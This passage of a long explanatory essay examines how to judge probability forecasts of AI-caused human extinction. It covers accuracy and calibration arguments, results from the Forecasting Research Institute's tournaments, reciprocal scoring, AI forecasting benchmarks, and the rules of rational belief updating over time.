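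A forecaster's record on other questions might still help. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run calibration is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any one event. Höltgen thinks a good record gives some support, and uses a theorem about random samples to show why. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are too high by 20 percentage points on average over a large set of questions. Fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 questions would make the average error look smaller than five points. A good record on a large sample is therefore strong evidence about the set it came from. But the theorem applies to a question about extinction only if we can treat that question as typical of the set, and a record on elections or rainfall gives little reason to do so.

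### The accuracy argument for the axioms

Accuracy can also reveal a fault in someone's credences before anything happens. The previous section described a person who was 60% confident that there would be an AI treaty and 60% confident that there wouldn't. A bookie could exploit her, but Joyce wanted an argument that didn't depend on money. Losing a bet is a practical problem and doesn't show that her beliefs represent the world badly.

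Her total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not there is a treaty. If she gave each claim 50%, the penalty would be 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50, in either case. So she can be sure that 50% and 50% are more accurate, without knowing anything about treaties. Philosophers say the second pair of credences dominates the first.

The same reasoning works for any credences a and b in a claim and its denial. Suppose they add up to 1 + e, where e is not zero. If she subtracts e/2 from each, they add up to 1, and her total penalty falls by e²/2 whichever claim is true. In her case e is 0.2, so her penalty falls by 0.02.

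Joyce proved in 1998 that something similar holds for every set of credences that violates the axioms of probability, if the measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions. Maher's *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* objects that two of the conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Later versions of the argument rely on different assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the result holds for any continuous and strictly proper measure, and no credences that obey the axioms are dominated.

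The argument still depends on the measure. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the penalty for 60% and 60% is 0.4 + 0.6, or 1, the same as for 50% and 50%. No other pair does better in both cases, so the argument fails. Joyce has defended proper measures by arguing that any credences that obey the axioms could be the only rational response to some evidence. Under an improper measure, a person with some such credences would expect another set to be at least as accurate, and could rationally switch to it. Someone can resist this defence by doubting that all credences that obey the axioms could be uniquely rational.

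The accuracy argument clearly works better than the betting argument for extinction. A bet on extinction is worthless because nobody could collect the winnings, but a credence in extinction would still have some degree of accuracy even if nobody were left to measure it.

In 2012, Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry, that the goal of accuracy might conflict with the goal of fitting the evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. She gives heads 70% and tails 60%. Every pair of credences that dominates hers gives heads something other than 70%, so she would have to abandon the one figure that clearly fits her evidence. Pettigrew's *Accuracy and Evidence* (2013) considers several ways to combine the two goals, including one that lets a person choose only among credences that fit the evidence. In this example, though, the 60% already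 conflicts with her evidence, because a 70% chance of heads means a 30% chance of tails. Credences of 70% and 30% fit the evidence and also obey the axioms.

### Coherent folly

The accuracy argument rules out only incoherent credences, meaning those that violate the probability axioms. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is someone who is 99.9% confident that AI will kill everyone next Tuesday and 0.1% confident that it won't. No other credences are certain to be more accurate than these, because any that scored better if people survived Tuesday would score worse if everyone died.

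A coherent person might not notice such a problem when the results come in. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad her record is so far. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a computer program's and revise them if they perform badly, although this breaks the rules of coherence. Kadane was less troubled by the theorem. He thought it reasonable to expect that, given an infinite future, one would learn everything that can be learned, and added that no finite record determines what will happen in the long run.

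Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be calibrated on a group of similar events only if she considers them independent. People who forecast several AI disasters decades ahead usually get no feedback, and the disasters are unlikely to be independent, since many depend on how hard alignment is. A forecaster can therefore be coherent and still expect her forecasts to be too high or too low as a group, without knowing which.

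### Whether a credence can be mistaken

Some philosophers think that a single credence can be reasonable or unreasonable, but not true or false. Hájek and Lin (2017), in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?*, compare a credence with an ordinary belief. Someone who believes that St. Louis is in Missouri represents the world as a certain way, and the world either is that way or isn't. Someone with a credence of 70% in rain doesn't represent the world as "70% rainy". She might think the chance of rain is already either 0 or 1 and be 70% confident that it is 1, in which case she is certain that the chance isn't 70%.

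A stricter version of this view allows even less criticism. *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, a collection of writings on quantum physics, includes a letter from 2000 stating that Bayesians do not class probability predictions as valid or invalid, and that only the rules of probability constrain them. On this view, a critic could not object to the person who expects everyone to die on Tuesday, but could object to someone who gives extinction 10% and survival 80%, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

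Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue instead that a credence is a belief about evidential probability. On this view, a person with a 10% credence in extinction believes that extinction is 10% likely given the evidence, and this belief can be false. The gambler who felt lucky and was 70% confident that a covered coin had landed heads would therefore be mistaken, because the evidence supported only 50% confidence.

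This fits the way people talk about AI risk. When one researcher says 10% and another says 1%, they seem to disagree, not just to feel differently. But Buchanan and Dogramaci also hold that people should judge such claims by the evidence they have when they judge them. If humanity is alive in 2037, everyone will know that it did not go extinct by the end of 2036. On their view, people should then call both "10%" and "1%" false, even if both forecasters were perfectly rational in 2026. Someone choosing between the two figures today needs to know which one today's evidence supports.

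If uniqueness is correct, only one figure can be right by that standard. Otherwise, the evidence may permit a range of figures, which are best described as "reasonable".

### Criticism before the outcome

A critic can check several things about a forecast before the outcome is known, including whether the event is well defined. Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" has no date, and people could argue forever about whether a particular future counted. Nobody can score such a forecast, and it is hard to say which evidence bears on it.

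The critic can also compare the forecast with the same person's other forecasts. Suppose someone breaks the axioms of probability by giving 10% to AI causing human extinction by 2036 but only 5% to AI killing at least a million people by then. Giving both events 7.5% would earn a lower total Brier penalty if neither happened, if both happened, or if AI killed at least a million people without causing extinction. The original pair therefore needs to change, although this doesn't show that 7.5% is a good estimate of either event.

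A coherent forecaster may still have neglected evidence. Suppose she gives 1% because a company's newest model passed a safety audit, but she hasn't read the appendix, where the auditors say they tested an older model. Her figure is unreasonable because she had the whole report on her desk, though it might be reasonable for someone who had access only to the summary.

Bad inference is often easier to prove. In the earlier example of a test for harmful goals, an alarm should raise the engineer's probability from 10% to 40%. If she raises it to 60% because the test raises an alarm for 60% of systems with such a goal, she has confused the probability of an alarm given a harmful goal with the probability of a harmful goal given an alarm.

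People can also mistake a limit for an estimate. The actress Angelina Jolie said her doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. *On Individual Risk* suggests that the figure came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for women with mutations in either of two genes. If so, someone turned an upper limit for a group into an estimate for one woman. Höltgen thinks she could still call such a figure her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on how her doctors had classified her. Readers similarly turn a limit into an estimate when they read Hubinger's ">10%" as 10%.

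These criticisms remain valid whatever happens. If the engineer's system turns out to have a harmful goal, 60% will have been more accurate than 40%, but she will still have misused the test.

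## Checking forecasts of an event that cannot be scored

Nobody can usefully score a single forecast of human extinction, so researchers have tried to check such forecasts indirectly, mostly by examining the same people's answers to other questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, who have a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI offered bonuses for persuasive arguments.

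The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. For a catastrophe, which meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction caused by AI, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

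Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. If a body of evidence permits only one rational credence, their continued disagreement is a bad sign, because the two sides had months to share their evidence. But the discussion was less thorough than the design suggests. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated questions. The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

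A separate survey of the public raised doubts about the numbers. When FRI asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought the choice of format would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter when the estimates in dispute are 0.38% and 3%.

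### The first 38 answers

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

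The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

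Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. All four results depended on how fast language models were improving in general. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of only two to four. If they had been independent, we could have multiplied the ratios between the columns, and they would have favoured that view by a factor of about 65.

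On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer only on AI.

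The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would help them decide whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The two may still be related, since 38 questions measure skill only roughly, but these results give no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.38% to one of 3%.

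Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. People who habitually expect little change tend to score well on such questions, and they will probably give a low estimate of extinction risk whether or not the risk is low.

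### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with other people's judgment. Two groups forecast the same event separately, and each forecaster is paid for predicting the median answer of the other group. If she reports r and the other group's median is m, her penalty could be

(r − m)².

The forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting the value she expects for m, the median of the other forecasts. If she believes the other forecasters are careful and have the same evidence, her best guess of their median is the probability she thinks the evidence supports. So she has a reason to study the question even though nobody will ever learn the answer.

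Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, tested the method with colleagues in 2021. On questions whose answers later became known, people rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome. The result is encouraging, but ordinary forecasters have some skill on the kind of questions tested. If most forecasters make the same mistake, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake.

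Suppose a researcher has seen an unreleased model and raised her credence in extinction from 1% to 10%. The other group hasn't seen it and will probably answer 1%, so she does best by reporting 1% as well. The payment gives her a reason to leave out the new information we would want to know. The same thing can happen without private information. If everyone believes 10% but expects everyone else to say 1%, each of them does best by saying 1%, and their predictions of each other's answers turn out to be correct.

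In the 2022 tournament, FRI avoided part of this problem by asking people to predict other participants' forecasts as well as give their own. Those who predicted the others best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgment in general, but the same pattern could arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1% and two people each expect others to agree with them. The one who believes 0.01% is wrong by about one percentage point, while the one who believes 10% is wrong by nine. When errors are measured in percentage points, people with low estimates can therefore look like better judges of their peers.

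### A share reported as a probability

A related device caused confusion in 2025, when FRI published a report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts repeatedly. FRI wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But it had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 over two slower scenarios. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal explained it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

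The two numbers can be very different. Adapting titotal's example, suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a probability of 23%. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

If she had the same opinion of the panel but answered 23%, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. Her best answer also depends on the penalty. LEAP used squared error, which makes 36% her best answer. If the penalty were the plain distance from the true share, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

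Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted he misread it. The report's footnote described yet another question, about the probability that the panelists would choose "rapid". Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave the expected share of votes, so the average is hard to interpret even with the right label.

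FRI corrected the wording in three places. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panelists' votes. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this point. titotal proposes asking experts directly for their probability of rapid progress and asking the question about the panel separately. FRI could then still score the panel question, and readers wouldn't have to infer one belief from the other.

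### Earlier events that would change people's minds

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that would make extinction seem more or less likely. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and for plausible earlier events that would change that probability a lot. One event could lead to another, so the answers formed a branching diagram. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

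An event is informative if it would change the forecast a lot and is reasonably likely to happen. Let U be extinction and C the earlier event. If we use the Brier penalty, the expected improvement from learning whether C happens is

P(C) × (P(U | C) − P(U))² + P(not C) × (P(U | not C) − P(U))².

The most that any information could achieve is P(U) × (1 − P(U)), which is the improvement from learning whether U itself will happen. Suppose someone gives extinction 1%, gives C 10%, and would move to 5% if C happened. Learning about C then provides about 1.8% of the maximum. An event that would move her all the way to 50%, but has only one chance in 10,000 of happening, provides about 0.2%. (These numbers are invented.)

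McCaslin and colleagues also expressed informativeness as a percentage of the maximum. They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The highest score, 6.3%, was for a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Another new question, about whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms by 2030 (for example, by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election), scored 3.6%. The highest score among the popular questions was 0.3%.

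Even the best question would therefore leave much undecided. The scores also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, and those expectations could be wrong. If AI takes away people's freedoms by 2030, we can score the forecasts of that event, but not the forecasters' estimates of how much it raises the probability of extinction.

An early event can help settle a dispute if the two sides give it different probabilities. If pessimists give a warning sign a 30% chance, optimists give it 5%, and it happens, that favours the pessimists by 6 to 1. But in the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators. If both sides make the same forecasts for the next few years, what happens in those years can't show which side is right about what comes later.

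### A million resolved questions

Forecasting platforms offer a much larger record than any tournament. A team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. The study, published in PNAS in October 2026 after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*, covers twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. Events that the platforms gave a p% probability happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) writes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that you "can't beat" this result.

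A Russian-language report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life. They later became more accurate mainly by separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The platforms consistently overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated that of election-related events.

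This is strong evidence that groups of people can attach meaningful probabilities to one-off events, such as a particular election. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the study measures the calibration of whole platforms, not of individuals like Hubinger. The price of a ticket on extinction would also be useless, because nobody could collect.

The finding about technology also seems to conflict with the recent history of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own errors. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath,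 a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

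Both findings could be true, since "technology" covers much more than AI benchmarks, but they suggest opposite corrections. Correcting for past forecasting errors therefore raises the reference class problem again. The forecast should be lower if an AI catastrophe is treated as a technology event, and perhaps higher if it is treated as a result of AI progress.

Part of the surprise about AI may come from when people check the forecasts. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains that a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Scoring the forecasts before then counts the events that happened early and leaves out the questions that are still open. In a sample of 2,018 Metaculus questions, only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected, yet including them visibly changed the measured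 calibration. The Olympiad medal entered FRI's results this way, because the question asked for the year of the first gold medal and would still be open if AI hadn't won one. The same applies to the researchers who said 2054. This bias doesn't explain the FrontierMath scores, which rose far above the level Todd had predicted for a fixed date. Todd also notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

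### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. FRI runs ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about future events so that models can't have learned the answers in training. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with its skilled human forecasters, meaning that the difference between them was not statistically significant (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a Metaculus comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

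Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the models may see the current price. *The copier line*, a critique based on 423,396 resolved market forecasts, argues that a good score on these questions may only show that a model can adjust a price slightly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This matters for extinction because a model would have no useful price to adjust. Many of the benchmark's other questions use real-world data series, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

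An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions in a day, so it can quickly build a longer record than any person. But that record can only include questions that resolve soon, so it is no better than a person's record as a test of forecasts for 2100.

### Whether skill carries over

The best argument for trusting good short-range forecasters is that much of their skill is general. They look up how often similar things have happened, notice when a chain of conditions makes an outcome less likely, and revise their views when they learn something. Anyone estimating the risk of extinction needs to do the same. A person who often gives 90% to things that don't happen has shown a fault that probably affects her other forecasts.

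There is also some evidence that people can forecast skillfully over long periods. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues that a fair test needs questions of medium difficulty. Nobody can name the American president 25 years in advance, and anyone could see that North Korea was more likely than Iceland to build nuclear weapons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, later reported with colleagues on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. People can therefore forecast some subjects skillfully decades ahead, but we can't assume that they can do so for all subjects.

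Such records are rare. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined older forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to judge.

Sceptics can also point out that most tests barely cover very small probabilities. To see whether 0.38% or 3% is the better figure for some class of events, we would need many events of that class. If none of 100 independent events happened, the evidence would favour 0.38% by about 14 to 1, because that result would have a probability of 68% at the lower figure and 5% at the higher one. A forecaster's answers to a hundred questions about rare floods or coups could show that she handles small probabilities well, but they would tell us little about whether she understands superintelligence.

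Good forecasters also disagree about AI. One commenter on FRI's announcement noted that several forecasters who did especially well in a contest run by the writer Scott Alexander put the risk higher than the average superforecaster did. These were only a few cases, chosen after the results were known, but they are still a reason not to assume that skilled forecasters in general would agree with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

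The errors about AI progress are more directly relevant, because extinction by AI requires very capable AI. But correcting them may not change the estimate much. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by estimating a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it causes extinction if it does. Even if she became certain it would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 0.76%. To reach the experts' 3%, she would also have to raise her estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is, and benchmark scores don't measure that danger directly.

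More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, and the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't. Either result would be evidence about who understood the speed of AI development, but a forecaster who was right about that could still be wrong about the danger.

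## How a stated probability should move over time

People can also check how a forecast of extinction changes over time. A forecaster who says 10% this year may say 5% or 30% next year, but the rules of probability limit what she can now expect next year's forecast to be.

### Today's credence as an average

Let H be extinction by the end of 2036, and let E be some evidence that may or may not turn up next year. H can come true with E or without it, so

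P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

If a forecaster revises her credence in a hypothesis H by Bayes' theorem, next year she will hold P(H | E) if evidence E has turned up and P(H | not E) if it hasn't. By the law of total probability, her credence today equals the average of those two credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

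The engineer's 10% credence in a hidden harmful goal equaled the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. An alarm, which had a 15% chance of sounding, would raise her credence to 40%, and silence would lower it to 4.7%. The weighted average is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4.7%, or about 10%. The same holds for any number of possible results and any number of steps, so an ideal reasoner's credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value.

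The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defends a looser rule, the General Reflection Principle, in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). It requires a person's present opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may later hold. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although under his own procedures any possible overnight data would bring the figure below 20% by morning. The 50% forecast is flawed whether or not it rains. Van Fraassen chose not to base the principle on betting arguments, which makes it easier to apply to extinction.

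Conservation also limits how confident someone can be of large changes. Suppose a person whose credence is 10% assigns probability q to it ever reaching 50%, and that she stops revising it if it does. Her final credence is at least 50% with probability q, and at least 0 otherwise, so it averages at least q × 50%. That average must equal 10%, so q is at most 20%. In general, the probability of ever rising from p to x is at most p/x.

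The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone at 99.99%, the figure Yampolskiy gave, can assign at most a 1% probability to their estimate ever falling to 99%. The limit also applies to repeated swings. Someone at 20% can assign at most a 2/3 probability to reaching 30%, and from there at most 7/8 to falling back to 20%, so ten such round trips have a probability below 0.5%. Someone who expects to swing between 20% and 30% every few weeks is probably reporting moods or remembering different parts of the evidence on different days.

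### Worry that people could have foreseen

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that many people were probably breaking this rule. People who hadn't worried about AI began to worry as each better model came out. If they had expected models to improve, they could have foreseen their reaction and should have been more worried already.

In his example, someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would give doom 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But when she imagines such a model in advance, she might guess that it would raise her estimate only to 20%, and so report 18%. When GPT-6 then turns out to be scary smart, as she expected, she jumps to 50%.

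Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would develop the kind of system that could cause one. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems exist. When he imagined machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

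The definition of conditional probability shows how much someone can blame on evidence she expected. Since P(H and E) is at most P(H),

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E).

If someone thought a piece of evidence was at least 50% likely to appear, seeing it can at most double the probability she gives to catastrophe. Carlsmith applied this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone who starts with that estimate and moves to 1% after seeing a new model must have thought the chance of it having those abilities was at most one in 50,000.

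The argument assumes that the later reaction is more reliable than the earlier estimate. Carlsmith admitted that this isn't always true, since someone who is afraid of flying shouldn't now raise her estimate of the chance of a crash just because she will panic on board. He trusted his future self about AI mainly because that self would know more. The argument also applies only to evidence that people expected. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI progress, so part of the growth in worry could be a proper response to surprise. People also shouldn't resist a better estimate because they gave a different one before. Carlsmith advised them to say "oops" if they said 0.1% last year and now believe 10%.

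### Likely small changes and unlikely large ones

Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the average of a forecaster's possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, equal her current credence, so she can often predict the direction of her next change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper is 99% sure that her credence will rise. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely rise of one point.

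Forecasts with a deadline often fall as time passes without the event. Suppose that a 10% risk of extinction is spread evenly over ten years. If extinction hasn't happened after five years, the probability that it happens in the remaining five is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. At the start, the forecaster can be 95% sure that the estimate will fall to this level, because there is only a 5% chance of extinction in the first five years. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.95 × 5.3% + 0.05 × 100%, which is still 10%.

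Nobody would be alive to hold that credence of 100%, but the average must still count extinction as 100%. Taken literally, van Fraassen's principle fails here, because she rightly holds 10% now, while the only credence she could hold after five years is 5.3%.

Hubinger's credence need not fall so steadily, since he was worried about systems that don't exist yet.

It can also be reasonable to become more worried over time. Carlsmith, borrowing from the AI researcher Katja Grace, described a passenger in a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so she starts with an 8% credence in dying. She expects to see no sign after the first mile, which would raise her credence to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence is likely but only slightly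 dangerous should expect to become a little more worried as it gets closer, but should not expect to reach 50%.

The LessWrong post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, by tailcalled, questions the advice that people whose worry keeps rising should move at once to where the trend leads. It imagines someone who believes that AI will cause an apocalypse unless somebody solves alignment first. Each year without a solution makes her slightly more worried, but a solution would sharply lower her credence in an apocalypse.

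The table compares this with the evenly spread risk. In the last column, a catastrophe comes at the end of ten years unless someone has solved alignment, and each year has a 9% probability of being the year of the solution. (These numbers are invented.)

| Years passed | Even risk, no catastrophe yet | No solution yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 11% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 18% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 53% |

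The credence in the last column rises every year, but the forecaster would be wrong to extrapolate that trend. At the start, the probability she gave to her credence reaching 53% was only 19%, the most that the p/x limit allows.

Sometimes a person should change her probability all at once. If she was calm only because she believed in one specific obstacle to dangerous AI, and an experiment shows that the obstacle doesn't exist, she has no reason to move slowly. In other cases she should move back. A commenter on the post described someone who hears one person after another announce a new belief and moves a little toward it each time. If they all rely on the same evidence, she has counted it repeatedly and may already have moved too far.

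Other people's slow movement towards someone's view is equally hard to interpret, because it can happen even when their original forecasts were more accurate overall. Yudkowsky once complained of watching others update, in predictable directions, towards views he had reached six years earlier. But suppose a well-calibrated group gives 90% to each of ten events, one person gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. The group gradually moves towards him in those nine cases. His average Brier score is still worse than the group's original one (0.098 against 0.090, where lower is better) because he also gave 99% to the event that didn't happen.

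### How much movement is too much

How much a probability moves in total can be more informative than which way it moves. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a series of credences. They define uncertainty at any moment as p(1 − p), where p is the current credence, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. If someone reasons by Bayes' theorem from a correct starting point, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

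The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence changes from p to p′, then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster knows p before the change, and p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for the whole series.

A credence that starts at 10% and ends at 0 or 100% loses 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of uncertainty, so its expected movement is 0.09. Each change of one percentage point adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to that movement. The credence would therefore take 900 steps on average if it moved only in one-point steps, and nine if it moved only in ten-point steps.

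Thomas Kwa applied this reasoning to AI in a post titled *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A credence that starts at 50% takes about 2,500 one-point steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, or four or five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. Starting at 10%, it would take nearly two a week. But a few very long series raise this average, and about half of those starting at 10% end within roughly 220 steps. A commenter, Lawrence, noted that a credence of 1% takes 99 steps on average but has a 50% chance of taking only one.

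Lawrence's main objection was that evidence may not arrive in small pieces. In the example of a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years, a forecaster who revises once a year makes ten changes of about one percentage point if humanity survives. Her total movement is then about 0.001, far below the average of 0.09. Almost all of the expected movement comes from cases where humanity goes extinct.

Kwa and Lawrence eventually agreed that some models of the evidence require frequent one-point changes and others don't. Kwa thinks news about AI mostly does require them, since a new AI system brings benchmark results, then public use, then months of research on its behaviour. Neither recommends trying to make frequent changes. Kwa's calculation is a good defence of someone whose estimate moves a little most weeks, but a forecaster who stays at 10% for months could be just as rational if she expects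 most of the decisive evidence to come late.

Augenblick and Rabin also turned the equality into a statistical test. In forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on a sports betting market satisfied the equality almost exactly once they excluded very small trades. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same equality to study when people overreact. If the finding in its title holds for AI, people probably overreact to minor news and underreact to major news.

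The test is of little use for judging one person's p(doom). A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64, so a critic would need to see 165 ten-point swings before rejecting her rationality at the usual 5% level. Too little movement in a single series doesn't show that a forecaster is irrational, because some kinds of evidence produce tiny changes most of the time. The test also usually fails to detect a wrong starting point. Someone who began at 10% when the evidence supported 1% could pass by responding correctly to everything she learned afterwards.

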